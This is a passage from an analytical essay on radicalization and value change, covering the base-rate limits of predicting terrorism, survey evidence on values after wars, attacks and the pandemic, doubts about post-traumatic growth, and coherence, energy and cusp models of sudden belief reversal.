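Different movements also attract different people. Nine of the 21 incels had a diagnosed mental illness, compared with 40 of the 299 jihadists. The National Institute of Justice's *What NIJ Research Tells Us About Domestic Terrorism* reports that radicalization varies with the structure of the group and the type of crime, so a single checklist is unlikely to suit every movement.

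Terrorism is hard to predict more because it is rare than because the risk factors are weak. Suppose ten people in a population of a million will carry out an attack, and a test much more accurate than any known test identifies 90% of future attackers and clears 95% of everyone else.

| | Future attackers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| In the population | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the test | 9 | about 50,000 |
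| Cleared by the test | 1 | about 950,000 |

Only about one in 5,600 flagged people would be a future attacker. Even if the test correctly cleared 99.9% of harmless people, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 to find the nine future attackers. For half of the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only nine of the million people.

The test is more useful when it is applied to a smaller group already selected for some other reason. Suppose that worried relatives and teachers refer 1,000 people to the police and that all ten future attackers are among them. The same test would then find nine attackers and wrongly flag about 50 other people, so roughly one in seven of those flagged would be a future attacker. But it could not identify an attacker whom nobody had referred.

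Researchers have therefore turned from profiles to changes in behaviour. Jayasumana and Klausen call the search for a profile futile and argue that people who are becoming dangerous go through recognisable steps. In Klausen's first report, time spent with extremist friends nearly always came before someone publicly expressed a desire to act, but no single sign appeared in every biography. The most common were seeking out a new religious authority (57%), looking for jihadist material (56%) and visible changes in lifestyle, such as growing a beard (54%).

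These percentages measure how often future offenders showed each sign. To predict who will offend, we also need to know how often other people show it, but Klausen studied only offenders. Thousands of young Muslims change mosque or grow a beard every year for peaceful reasons. The incels don't provide a comparison group, because they had all committed or attempted violence too. Jayasumana and Klausen also found no typical path among them.

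Pilkington's *Beyond Endpoints* describes research on people who stop short of violence. Her contributors spent time with young people in Islamist and far-right circles and asked what kept them from going further. Such work can uncover protective influences that a study of offenders would miss, although researchers can't be sure that someone they talk to today won't turn violent next year.

### Leaving without changing one's mind

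Researchers distinguish between disengagement, which means that someone stops taking part in extremist violence, and deradicalization, which means that they give up the beliefs behind it. Hamid and colleagues cite research suggesting that former violent extremists rarely change their beliefs and more often lose the motivation to defend them. In their own experiment, the men also became less willing to fight, although most of their causes were still sacred to them months later.

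Former terrorists' autobiographies support this. In 2017 Mary Beth Altier and colleagues analysed 87 of them and found that people more often said they left because of disappointment with the group's strategy, quarrels with other members or exhaustion than because their beliefs had changed. These accounts are not neutral, since an author who still sympathises with the cause may prefer to blame its leaders, and one who wants forgiveness may exaggerate how much his beliefs have changed.

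Leaving is therefore weak evidence of a second change in values. A man who quits because his commander is corrupt may still put the cause above everything. Another may quit because he has just become a father. He may have valued family all along, and now he has a child who needs him at home.

Some people do report deeper change. Sieckelinck's *Transitional Journeys Into and Out of Extremism* describes 34 interviews with former extremists and their relatives in Denmark and the Netherlands, in which radicalization often coincided with the social and emotional difficulties of becoming an adult. Some may therefore leave extremism partly because they grow out of those difficulties.

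Jason Walters was a teenager when he joined the Hofstad Group, the Dutch jihadist network behind the 2004 murder of the filmmaker Theo van Gogh. He threw a hand grenade at police during a raid that year and spent eight years in prison, where he says he deradicalized. He told JTA, a Jewish news agency, that he had been extremely susceptible to conspiracy theories and that antisemitism had been part of his entire worldview. He mainly describes giving up beliefs about who controls the world. His values may have changed too, but nobody measured them when he joined or when he left.

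## Does trauma change what people value?

The best evidence on whether frightening events can change a person's priorities without physically harming the brain comes from surveys of values that were already under way when a war, terrorist attack or epidemic began. These events affect whole populations at once, so a survey occasionally captures people's values beforehand. Researchers rarely have such earlier measurements for people who join extremist movements, because nobody knows in advance who will join. Most people in these surveys were not traumatised in the clinical sense, which usually means facing death, serious injury or sexual violence.

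### Before and after October 2023

*Value changes during war* (Mizrahi, Roziner and Tartakovsky, 2025) measured the values of 600 Jewish Israelis aged 18 to 35 several weeks before Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, and again eight months later, during the war in Gaza. On average, participants came to care more about the security of society and power over other people, and less about achievement and the freedom to choose their own actions.

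These are narrow values from the 19-part version of Schwartz's circle, so most of the average ranking seems to have changed little. The shifts may also have been small, since a study that measures 600 people twice can usually detect an average change as small as about a tenth of a standard deviation. That is roughly the size of the change that the 2008 financial crisis caused in young Europeans' values.

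The pattern mostly fits the circle. Security and power, which are adjacent, both rose, while self-direction, which conflicts with security, fell. Achievement doesn't fit, because it is next to power but fell.

How people's values changed depended on whom they feared for. Those who felt more threatened themselves showed a larger rise in how much they valued dominance and humility, and a larger drop in concern for the welfare of all people. Those who feared more for people close to them lost less of their wish for independence and came to put less weight on their own safety, as a parent with a son in the army might. But people rated the threat themselves, and someone whose values had shifted towards security may also have become quicker to see danger.

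For every value, people who had rated it highly before the war showed a smaller change in it. Someone who already prized security, for example, may have had little room to prize it more. Some high scorers may also have returned towards the average, as the anxious Hong Kong converts may have.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group, since no young Israelis escaped the war. Eight months is too short for ordinary ageing to explain much, but the war also brought military service, lost income and political conflict, and any of these could have changed people's values.

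### How long does the shift last?

A much smaller study suggests that values can change a lot in two months, at least in young people. Daniel, Fortuna and colleagues (2013), in *Brief Report*, followed 39 Israelis with an average age of 13 and a half, whose home region came under rocket fire during the 2006 war with Hezbollah. As the researchers expected, values that help people manage anxiety, such as security, tradition and power, grew stronger, while values concerned with growth and with other people grew weaker. The combined score for security, tradition and power rose by 1.49 standard deviations in boys and 1.35 in girls.

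These figures divide the rise by the spread of scores at the start. The spread was much wider by the end, and using both spreads gives a rise of about one standard deviation. That is still very large, but the war may not have caused all of it. The teenagers first answered 12 days into the war, so their peacetime values are unknown. They then flew to a four-week summer camp in Detroit, which could also have changed their priorities. About 70% of the boys' rise came more than a week after the ceasefire. Eight of the 39 missed the last questionnaire, and the researchers filled in their answers statistically. Values are also less settled at 13 than in adulthood.

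People may value security more after a terrorist attack, but the rise can fade quickly. *Values Following a Major Terrorist Incident* (Verkasalo, Goodwin and Bezmenova, 2006) compared matched groups of Finnish pupils and university students questioned before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pupils questioned the day after the attacks rated security higher and stimulation lower than those questioned before. In the next two groups of pupils, security had fallen back towards its earlier level, and the university students showed a similar pattern.

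Each group contained different people, so the study can't show whether any individual changed and changed back. The averages suggest a brief reaction to alarming news from another continent. A rise that fades within weeks is better described as a temporary concern with safety than a change of values.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a longer threat, and some of its effects lasted longer. In *Changes in values and well-being amidst the COVID-19 pandemic in Poland*, Bojanowska, Kaczmarek and colleagues measured adults' values nine months before the first lockdown, two weeks into it and two weeks after that. People valued security more at first, but this increase had largely disappeared by the third survey. They still valued humility, obedience to rules, concern for nature and independence of thought more than before the pandemic. We wouldn't expect the last of these if people had simply turned toward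 safety.

*Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* (Vecchione, 2022) describes an Australian panel that began in 2017. Conservation values (security, conformity and tradition) had risen by April 2020 and declined only slightly by the end of the year. Openness to change fell, then returned to its earlier level. Both changes were larger in people who worried more about the virus.

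Vecchione questioned 187 Italians in July 2020, when infections were low, and again in November, at the height of the second wave. None of the four groups of values changed on average, although he had expected conservation values to rise. People's scores in the two surveys, 100 days apart, correlated at 0.71 to 0.78, about what one would expect in ordinary times. He had no measurements from before the pandemic, so his participants may already have changed in the spring.

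In both the Australian panel and the study of the war in Gaza, researchers took their last measurements before the danger had passed. Valuing security more could be a reasonable response to a threat, and the increase might end when the threat does. To find out, researchers would need to question the same people again several years after the danger ends.

### Pooling the events

Pop and David, whose meta-analysis found a small average change across all life events, also compared types of event. The table shows their estimates in standard deviations, with the number of samples in brackets.

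| Event | Conservation | Openness to change | Self-enhancement | Self-transcendence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War or terrorism | 0.94 (3) | – | – | – |
| Regional economic events | 0.79 (2) | 0.23 (2) | 0.37 (2) | 0.20 (2) |
| Education | 0.32 (9) | 0.23 (10) | 0.29 (11) | 0.31 (11) |
| Emigration | 0.22 (4) | 0.21 (3) | 0.20 (3) | – |
| Deliberate interventions | – | – | 0.50 (3) | 0.51 (6) |
| Passing of time | 0.46 (7) | 0.36 (6) | 0.28 (7) | 0.37 (8) |

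War appears to have the largest effect, but the estimate adds little to the studies already described. Pop and David's reference list contains only three studies of war or terrorism, which cover the 39 Israeli adolescents, the Finns, and soldiers in Afghanistan. The table also can't show that conservation rose, because its figures seem to ignore the direction of change. Pop and David report a standard deviation of 5.847 for the war estimate and attribute it to small, mixed samples. But 5.847 is also their test statistic, so the reported standard deviation is probably a copying error. Their other figures imply a standard error of about 0.16.

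Pop and David's estimate for economic events is a reason to doubt their other estimates. Their largest sample, of 54,931 people, is evidently the survey of young Europeans around the 2008 crisis, in which tradition and security values rose by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Pop and David's estimate is about ten times as large. Unless values changed enormously in their other economic sample, the two analyses can't be measuring the same thing.

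### Growth after trauma

Many survivors say that trauma changed them for the better. In the 1990s the psychologists Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun named this post-traumatic growth and described five areas in which people may improve: personal strength, appreciation of life, relationships, new possibilities and spirituality. Their 21-item questionnaire asks people how much a crisis changed them, using statements such as "I have more compassion for others". Only some of these changes involve values. For example, a widow who discovers that she can manage alone has learned about her abilities, but her priorities may be the same as before.

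To answer the questionnaire, people have to remember their earlier selves and judge how much of the difference the crisis caused. Frazier, Tennen and colleagues (2009), in *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?*, tested whether people can do this. They surveyed students twice, two months apart, about the same areas of life, and 122 of the students went through a traumatic event in between. If these students judged their growth accurately, those who reported the most should also have improved the most between the two surveys.

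In Frazier's study, the growth that students reported after a trauma mostly did not match their measured change. *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth* (Boals, Bedford and Callahan, 2019) reports that perceived growth correlated at only 0.22 with change on the most closely matched measure, explaining about 5% of the differences in measured growth. Perceived growth correlated at 0.29 with change in religious commitment, and much more strongly, at 0.52, with positive reframing, or looking for something good in what happened. Students who reported more growth had also become more distressed.

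Boals and colleagues repeated the test over a single semester, with 64 students who had experienced a trauma between the two surveys. Perceived growth correlated at −0.22 with measured growth, which was not statistically significant. Weighted by sample size, the correlations from the two studies average about 0.07, or almost no relationship. Boals and colleagues also cite five similar studies that found no relationship and one that did, but that one studied the move to high school rather than a trauma.

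At the end of the semester, they also asked students to rate how they had been doing at the beginning. The remembered change correlated at 0.67 with the measured change, and Boals and colleagues conclude that students perceived their general change accurately. That conclusion is too generous, because they calculated both changes by subtracting an earlier score from the same final score. Two such differences will correlate at about 0.5 even if the three scores are unrelated, provided they vary equally. A better test is to compare students' remembered ratings of the start of the semester with the ratings they gave at the time. Across all the students, these correlated at 0.59, so after only three months, the remembered ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in the original ones.

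These studies don't rule out real growth after trauma. The students' traumas ranged from car accidents to assaults, and many may have been too mild to make anyone rethink their life. Real growth may also take years. Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann (2018) pooled 122 studies that followed people over time and found upward trends in self-esteem, relationships and sense of control. But these trends appeared after happy events as well as painful ones, so suffering may not cause them.

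### Why survivors may overestimate change

People can use the growth questionnaire to report how much they have grown, but not that they have got worse. In the study by Boals and colleagues, students who had been through a trauma reported some growth, although their average rating of how their lives were going had fallen slightly, from 95.6 to 91.0.

People also tend to think they are improving even when nothing dramatic has happened to them. Someone who believes she is wiser than she was at 20 may credit the car crash she survived at 23. Boals and colleagues cite evidence that distress makes people exaggerate their improvement more. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert calls such habits of thought a "psychological immune system" because they protect self-esteem when life goes badly.

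If belief in growth is partly a way of coping, the people who most need to cope should report the most growth. In the study by Boals and colleagues, perceived growth correlated at 0.43 with increased distress and at 0.38 with symptoms of post-traumatic stress. It was also higher in students who tended to cope by avoidance before the trauma, such as by refusing to believe that something bad had happened. Boals and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the belief is harmful. It may comfort people who would otherwise feel even worse.

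Adults overestimate change too. Gander and Wagner (2021), in *Character Growth Following Collective Life Events*, asked 366 German-speaking adults whether the first wave of COVID-19 had changed 24 strengths of character, such as kindness and bravery. All of them had rated their strengths before the pandemic, and some did so again afterwards. Participants thought most of the strengths had changed in themselves and in someone close to them, but the only measured increases were in humility and prudence. People who know a survivor well may therefore misjudge how much the survivor has changed, and research on converts has the same problem.

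The same caution applies to opinion polls. In JPPI's *Study*, a survey by an Israeli policy institute, 28% of Jewish Israelis felt their faith in God had grown stronger since the war began, and 9% felt it had weakened. But 49% believed the faith of their friends and relatives had grown. Both could be true, since people might get that impression from a few friends or relatives whose faith grew. Neither figure, however, comes from comparing people's answers before and after the war.

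### Predicting who changes, and how

After an attack or at the start of a war, the safest prediction is that people will on average care somewhat more about security, at least for a few weeks. This doesn't help much in predicting how any one person will change. Suppose the average rise is 0.2 standard deviations and people's scores before and after correlate at 0.75, as they did in Italy. If individual changes follow a bell curve, about four in ten people will score lower on security than before, although some of those drops will be noise.

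Vecchione found that such differences between people were larger than chance would produce. The 44 Italians whose finances had worsened during the pandemic were more likely to have raised the priority they gave to conservation values. But worsening finances explained only about 3% of the variation in how people changed, and participants reported their earlier finances from memory.

A person's existing commitments may better predict the direction of change. Terror management theory holds that people reminded of death cling more tightly to the beliefs and standards of their own group, so the same threat should move different groups in different directions. Naveh-Kedem and Sverdlik, in *Changing prosocial values following an existential threat* (2019), studied 105 people around the time of a large Israeli military operation and found that universalism changed differently on the political left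 and right. They had also expected everyone to care more about people close to them, but found this only in a separate 54-person experiment on the effect of being reminded of death.

People's religious responses to war are similarly split. *Widespread Religious and Spiritual Change Due to War* draws on responses from 1,278 Jewish Israeli students during the war that began in 2023. Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *When War Shakes Faith* reports that students from more religious communities were far more likely to have become more religious, while some, especially secular students, had become less so. If these accounts are accurate, the war mostly strengthened commitments people already had.

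In a reversal, by contrast, a devout pacifist might come to prize power above everything after an attack. Some survivors may change this much, but average scores can't show how many do. The people most likely to change are probably those who suffered most, such as torture survivors, and researchers almost never have a record of their values from before the trauma.

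## How could a whole belief system reorganize at once?

A devout pacifist who came to prize power above everything would have to change many beliefs and priorities at about the same time. Philosophers, psychologists and physicists have built models in which beliefs support or conflict with one another, so a change in one can lead to changes in all the others without a separate cause for each.

### Beliefs that have to fit together

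The philosopher Paul Thagard treats deciding what to believe as a problem of working out which ideas fit together. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) formalizes this problem. Two elements, such as beliefs or goals, have a positive constraint between them if they support each other, for instance because one explains the other, and a negative constraint if they conflict. Each constraint has a weight, and the person has to accept or reject every element. Accepting both elements or rejecting both satisfies a positive constraint, while accepting only one satisfies a negative constraint. The most coherent set of beliefs satisfies the greatest total weight of constraints.

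Imagine that Nina has belonged to a religious community for ten years, and that five of her possible beliefs are linked like this:

| First belief | Second belief | Relation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader is honest | His teachings are true | Support | 2 |
| His teachings are true | I should stay | Support | 1 |
| The leader is honest | Former members' accusations are true | Conflict | 2 |
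| Former members' accusations are true | My sister was right to warn me | Support | 1 |

The leader has always treated Nina well, which adds support of weight 1 to the belief that he is honest. If she believes he is honest, accepts his teachings, decides to stay, and rejects the accusations and her sister's warning, she satisfies every constraint, for a total weight of 7.

Then she sees bank records showing that the leader stole donations. Suppose this evidence counts against his honesty with a weight of 6, and she changes one belief at a time whenever doing so raises the total.

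| What Nina does | Total weight satisfied |
|---|---|
| Keeps all her old beliefs | 7 |
| Stops believing that the leader is honest | 8 |
| Rejects his teachings | 9 |
| Accepts the accusations | 10 |
| Decides not to stay | 11 |
| Accepts that her sister was right | 12 |

The records bear directly only on the leader's honesty, but Nina ends up reversing all five beliefs.

If the records had a weight of only 4, she would change nothing. Giving up the leader's honesty alone would lower her total from 7 to 6, although reversing all five beliefs would raise it to 10. She is at a local maximum, where no single change improves the total but a larger reorganization would. If two smaller scandals of weight 3 came one after the other, the first would therefore change none of her beliefs and the second would reverse them all. William James similarly thought that a final shock could bring down a mind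 that had slowly weakened.

The result also depends on the other weights. If the link between the teachings and staying had a weight of 3 instead of 1, Nina would conclude that the leader was a thief and her sister was right, but she would still believe the teachings and stay. To predict whether her whole outlook will change, we need to know beforehand how strong these links are.

There are only 32 ways of accepting or rejecting five beliefs. With 100 beliefs there are about 10³⁰, and no one knows a quick method that always finds the best one. Thagard usually looks for a good combination with a simple artificial neural network. Each belief has a unit, with excitatory links between beliefs that support each other and inhibitory links between beliefs that conflict. Every unit starts with a slight activation, such as 0.01, and the program repeatedly adjusts each unit according to the units linked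 to it. When the activations stop changing, the beliefs whose units are above a threshold count as accepted. Thagard and Verbeurgt report that networks built this way for scientific and legal disputes, some with over 150 propositions, settled within 200 rounds of adjustment. However, a network may settle on a local maximum or never settle.

Such a network starts every unit with the same activation, so it has no record of what the person used to believe. Given Nina's beliefs and the weaker evidence of weight 4, it would reject the leader straight away. Nina resists that evidence, and later changes everything at once, because we assumed that she starts from her existing beliefs and changes them one at a time.

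The assumption is plausible because people rarely reconsider everything they believe from the beginning. Thagard and Verbeurgt also describe a cruder procedure that considers each element once, in order. It can accept the weaker of two rival explanations because that one came first. They suggest that limited attention and memory may make people reason in a similar way. The idea that beliefs shift together has some experimental support. In research described by Simon (2004), changing one piece of information also shifted people's judgements on barely related questions.

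### Adding feelings to the network

Thagard later added emotions in a program called HOTCO, short for "hot coherence". Each element also has a valence, which is how positive or negative it feels (Thagard and Larocque, 2020, *Mapping Emotional Change in Psychotherapy*). An element's valence depends on the valences of the elements linked to it and on how fully the person accepts those elements.

Suppose Nina links fasting to pleasing God, which has a valence of +0.9, and to hunger, which has a valence of −0.4. If she fully accepts both links, fasting has a combined valence of +0.5 and she wants to fast. If she stops believing that fasting pleases God, only the hunger remains and the valence falls to −0.4. She no longer wants to fast, although she may still care just as much about pleasing God. Reorganizing beliefs can therefore change what someone wants without changing their values.

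Thagard and Larocque compare sudden emotional change to the way a drawing can look like a duck one moment and a rabbit the next. One of their examples is Chris, a man in his fifties who blamed himself for his son's cocaine addiction and was considering suicide. His therapist encouraged him to see himself as a kind of hero for trying to help his son, and his wife as a teammate. He became more enthusiastic about life and stopped considering suicide. In the network, positive links between these ideas replaced a cluster of guilt and helplessness.

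The example illustrates the theory but doesn't test it. Chris was a patient of Larocque's, and the maps show his beliefs before and during therapy but don't show how quickly he changed. He may also have cared about his son just as much throughout.

It is also easy to adjust such a model until it gives the desired answer. A review of Thagard's book *Hot Thought* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes this criticism of his simulation of the jury in the O. J. Simpson murder trial. The program seems to reach a not-guilty verdict only because Thagard increased the influence of emotion. Anyone who chooses the weights after a conversion could probably reproduce it, so a convincing test would require fixing the weights beforehand.

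### Energy and attractors

Physicists use similar mathematics to study magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Applied to beliefs, it gives each combination of accepted and rejected beliefs a number called its energy:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σ hᵢ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is +1 if the person accepts belief i and −1 if they reject it. The link wᵢⱼ between beliefs i and j is positive if they support each other and negative if they conflict. The term hᵢ is the outside influence on belief i, such as evidence or social pressure. The symbol Σ means "add up". The first sum counts each pair of beliefs twice, so the formula halves it.

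Each satisfied constraint lowers the energy by its weight, and each violated one raises it by its weight, so lower energy means higher coherence. After Nina sees the bank records, her old beliefs have an energy of −1. Her five changes each lower it by 2, bringing it to −11.

To see why the energy can only fall, consider the total pull on one belief:

uᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ sⱼ + hᵢ

If uᵢ is positive, the other beliefs and the outside influence together favour accepting belief i, and if it is negative, they favour rejecting it. Suppose the person checks one belief at a time and changes it only if it conflicts with the sign of uᵢ. Each change then lowers the energy by 2|uᵢ|. Since the energy falls with every change and there are finitely many combinations of beliefs, the changes must eventually stop.

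They stop at an attractor, a stable state to which a system returns after small disturbances. We can picture the energy as a landscape in which a ball rolls into the nearest valley. New evidence changes the landscape, and if it removes the valley the ball is in, the ball rolls into another one.

The physicist John Hopfield showed in 1982 that a network with symmetrical links always settles if its units change one at a time. If either condition is missing, the network may never settle. Suppose two beliefs support each other but the person accepts only one. If both update at the same moment, each copies the other's old state, so the accepted belief becomes the rejected one and the cycle repeats forever. One-way effects can cause cycles too. Thagard and Larocque acknowledge that their symmetrical links leave out cause and effect, which often runs in one direction.

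### When a worldview jumps

In a large network, we can follow the average belief instead of each one. Each belief has the value +1 if it fits the person's current worldview and −1 if it fits the opposite one. The average, m, is then near +1 for a convinced believer and near −1 for someone equally convinced of the opposite. If we assume that every belief supports every other equally, the pull on each one is m + h, where h is outside pressure.

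People also waver, so assume that each belief usually follows the pull but sometimes goes against it. The average then has to satisfy

m = tanh(b(m + h))

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. The number b measures how strongly beliefs constrain one another compared with random wavering. The average appears on both sides of the equation because it influences each belief and is calculated from all of them.

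If b is less than 1, only one average satisfies the equation at any outside pressure. If b is greater than 1 and the pressure is weak, three averages satisfy it. The highest and lowest are stable, and the middle one is a tipping point between them. The table shows what happens as the pressure slowly changes.

| Outside pressure, h | Strong links (b = 2), starting as a believer | Strong links (b = 2), starting as an unbeliever | Weak links (b = 0.8) |
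|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 0.20 | 0.98 | −0.87 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0 |
| −0.20 | 0.87 | −0.98 | −0.52 |
| −0.25 | 0.80 | −0.99 | −0.58 |
| −0.30 | −0.99 | −0.99 | −0.63 |

With strong links, the believer barely changes as the pressure falls from 0.30 to −0.20. The positive state disappears where m² = 1 − 1/b. For b = 2, this happens at an average m of about 0.71 and a pressure of about −0.27. If the pressure falls any further, the average drops from 0.71 to −0.99.

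Removing the pressure does not undo the change, an effect called hysteresis. When h returns to 0, the former believer stays at −0.96, and the average becomes positive again only when h exceeds about +0.27. Similarly, the woman in Madrid still believed in God after surgeons had removed most of her tumour, although her belief could have lasted for other reasons.

With weak links, the same change in pressure moves the average smoothly from 0.63 to −0.63, and reversing the pressure moves it back. So a person's beliefs may change greatly without a sudden jump. A jump occurs only if the links are strong and the system starts in the old state.

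The equation also assumes that every belief is linked equally to every other, which is unlikely to be true of anyone's mind. If someone's religious beliefs are tightly linked to each other but only loosely to their views on money or politics, the religious beliefs could reverse while the others stay much the same.

The equation describes the states in which a person's beliefs could settle, but it doesn't specify whether moving between them takes an afternoon or five years. A jump in the model is abrupt relative to the change in pressure, but it can still happen slowly. The many months that jihadists usually spent radicalizing therefore neither confirm nor rule out a jump.

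### Why attention might matter

*The polarization within and across individuals* (Van der Maas, Dalege and Waldorp, 2020) applies this idea to attitudes. A later paper that uses its model, *Consensus Formation Among Mobile Agents in Networks of Heterogeneous Interaction Venues*, gives the example of eating meat. A person's attitude to meat is a network that includes beliefs about the climate, a love of steak and a habit of eating burgers. Someone who rarely thinks about the subject can believe that meat harms the climate and still eat it. The more attention they pay to the subject, the harder the contradiction is to tolerate.

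Attention therefore does the same job as b in the equation for the average belief. *Consensus Formation Among Mobile Agents in Networks of Heterogeneous Interaction Venues* (2023) describes the result with a simpler equation:

rate of change of opinion = −φ³ + (A − A₀)φ + I

Here φ is the person's opinion, A is their attention, A₀ is the level of attention above which jumps become possible, and I is outside influence. Near the critical point, this equation has the same form as the tanh equation. Mathematicians call the pattern a cusp. On a graph of attention against outside influence, two opposite opinions are both stable inside a wedge that starts at a point where attention equals A₀ and widens as attention rises. Inside the wedge, a person's opinion depends on their past as well as their present circumstances.

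Two stable opinions exist as long as outside influence, in either direction, is weaker than 2((A − A₀)/3)^1.5, where A is attention. Doubling the amount by which attention exceeds A₀ therefore makes the push needed to change someone's mind about 2.8 times as strong. If arguing with a committed believer makes him think about the subject more, it could make him harder to persuade.

Attention can also change opinions without any new evidence. In the tanh equation, under a slight pressure of −0.1, a person's average opinion goes from −0.33 to −0.97 as attention, b, rises from 0.8 to 2. Losing interest can also change an opinion suddenly. Under a pressure of −0.2, a believer's average can stay positive at b = 2, but if b falls below about 1.7, the positive state disappears and the average jumps to about −0.96. So a person might abandon a cause at a time when they are thinking about it less.

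Van der Maas and colleagues also connected these individual networks into a society in which people discuss an issue. *Polarisation in increasingly connected societies* (2025) compares their model with several others and notes that involvement with an issue plays a double role in it, so polarization increases in highly connected societies. According to the University of Amsterdam, the researchers called the work "just a first attempt" at modelling networks of individuals who are themselves networks. Dalege and colleagues have since developed it into a broader theory of networks of beliefs, according to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field.

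Mock and Homer-Dixon (2017), in *The Ideological Conflict Project*, suggest using catastrophe theory, the branch of mathematics that includes the cusp, to model how quickly groups change psychologically when violence breaks out in political conflicts.

### Cults and a fragile consensus

Other people can stabilize a person's belief system or help to overturn it. *Collective Dynamics of Belief Evolution under Cognitive Coherence and Social Conformity* (Rodriguez, Bollen and Ahn, 2015) models 10,000 people who each try to keep their own beliefs coherent and to agree with their neighbours. A belief is a positive or negative association between two concepts. For example, Alice loves football and supports a team called the Eagles, but now associates the Eagles with match-fixing, which she thinks is incompatible with football. She can resolve the conflict by changing any one of the three associations.

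In the model, each person has five concepts, which gives ten associations and ten groups of three concepts. A group is stable if the product of its three associations is positive. At each step, someone passes one association to a neighbour. The neighbour accepts it if it lowers a combined score for incoherence and disagreement with others. Otherwise, the neighbour may still accept it, but is less likely to the more it would raise the score.

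Suppose someone moves from one perfectly coherent set of associations to another by changing how one concept relates to the other four, one relation at a time. The number of unstable groups, out of ten, rises from zero to three and then four, falls to three, and returns to zero after the fourth change. The person must first become less coherent, but after the second change, each further change increases coherence. This pattern explains why a coherent believer can resist for a long time and then convert quickly.

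Its height depends on how much the person cares about coherence. If we ignore the influence of neighbours and use a setting from several of Rodriguez and colleagues' simulations, a person whose beliefs are fully coherent would accept the first conflicting association about 55% of the time. If coherence mattered five times as much to him, he would accept it about 5% of the time.

Rodriguez and colleagues then simulated a society in which everyone shared the same incoherent beliefs. When they gave 1% of the population random beliefs, the consensus collapsed and people eventually agreed on a different, more coherent set. A society that shared coherent beliefs stayed stable. The researchers suggest that war or economic depression could have a similar effect by making familiar beliefs incoherent.

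Knowing that a worldview is about to collapse would not be enough to predict what will replace it. With five concepts, 16 of the 1,024 possible sets of associations are perfectly coherent, and all 16 score equally well in the model.

The model may also explain how cults survive. Rodriguez and colleagues placed a small community with coherent beliefs next to a much larger one with different beliefs. The small community kept its beliefs when it had few ties to outsiders. If its members cared enough about coherence, it could survive even when they mixed freely with everyone else. It was also harder to convert when the majority's beliefs were less coherent, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the truth can be more complicated and less coherent than a cult's dogma. Zealots, people who never change their minds, could convert a whole society with less than half as many people if their own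 beliefs were coherent than if they weren't.

This fits Lofland and Stark's observation that converts to a small religious movement had weak ties to outsiders. But everyone in the simulation has the same five concepts and cares equally about coherence. The simulation can show that the two forces are enough to produce a lasting cult, but not that they explain any real cult.

### A jump built into the rules

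Chuang, D'Orsogna and Chou (2018), in *A Bistable Belief Dynamics Model for Radicalization within Sectarian Conflict*, assume the jump, whereas in the models described so far it follows from how beliefs are linked. Their simulated people each have eight neighbours on a grid. Everyone has a belief between −1 and +1 and is either tolerant or radical, which here means intolerant of different views. A person becomes radical when social tension rises above 1 and becomes tolerant again only when it falls below 0.1. Between those levels, tolerant people stay tolerant and radical people stay radical.

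Chuang and colleagues calculate the tension a person feels by squaring the difference between that person's belief and each neighbour's, multiplying each square by a sensitivity, and adding the results. In their standard simulation, the sensitivity is 0.03 between two tolerant people and 0.6 if either is radical. A tolerant person who disagreed completely with eight tolerant neighbours would feel a tension of only 0.96, just short of the threshold. But one radical neighbour with the opposite belief would create a tension of 2.4. A single radical can therefore set off radicalization that spreads across the grid.

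When Chuang and colleagues lowered both sensitivities, the first radical converted nobody. When they raised the sensitivity between tolerant people to 0.06, some of those people became radical without ever meeting a radical.

Once radical, people rarely become tolerant again. A radical's belief would have to be within about 0.14 of every neighbour's for the tension to fall below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds is only part of the reason. Radicals also react 20 times as strongly to disagreement, which would make their state hard to reverse even if the thresholds were the same. Chuang and colleagues found that changing the lower threshold had almost no effect on how radicalization spread, because tension in a mixed population rarely fell.

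They acknowledge that they put the two stable states into the model without explaining what causes them. They can therefore use their simulations to explore what would follow if people radicalize in jumps, such as how a government might slow the spread, but the simulations are not evidence that people do. In the simulations, a strong, neutral message that appealed to people with a wide range of beliefs worked best.

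### From beliefs to values

Most of these models describe beliefs and attitudes, so applying them to values requires a further assumption. *A Complex Systems Approach to the Study of Ideology* treats ideologies as networks of ideas with feelings attached, and those networks could include a person's priorities. Schwartz's circle of values would suggest which links are positive and which are negative. If those links were strong enough, a large change in one value could reorder the rest at once.

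However, people can hold opposed values at the same time. A man who wants both safety and adventure may settle for a steady job and a motorbike, but he can't consistently believe that his leader is both honest and a thief. If conflicts between values are weaker than conflicts between beliefs, a person's worldview could change suddenly while their values changed gradually or hardly at all. For example, Nina might leave her community within a week but still spend the next ten years serving God somewhere else.

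## Do real people change the way these models say?

In a model where beliefs support one another, someone like Nina can change her whole outlook at once. But a person who changed a lot in a month may have changed quickly without a jump. Four predictions of the jump models could help distinguish the two cases.

| Prediction | What it means | What researchers need to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | People who care about an issue are firmly for or against it | The opinions of many people |
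| Rare middle positions | Someone who switches sides spends little time in between | One person's opinion, often, during the change |
| Hysteresis | The new opinion outlasts the pressure that caused it | One person's opinion as the pressure rises and after it falls |
| Warning signs | Before a jump, opinions fluctuate more and recover more slowly from disturbances | One person's opinion, many times, before the change |

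Most research has tested weaker claims, such as whether related beliefs move together. Models without jumps predict that too.

### Attitudes that move together

Holyoak, Spellman and Ullman (1993), in *A Coherence Model of Cognitive Consistency*, surveyed 129 students in Los Angeles during the first two days of the 1991 Gulf War and again two weeks later. Students whose support for the war had changed also tended to change their attitudes to pacifism, isolationism, Saddam Hussein and the legitimacy of American intervention, in directions that fitted their new position. The change in attitudes to pacifism is the most interesting, because pacifism is close to a value and the events of those two weeks had little direct bearing on it.

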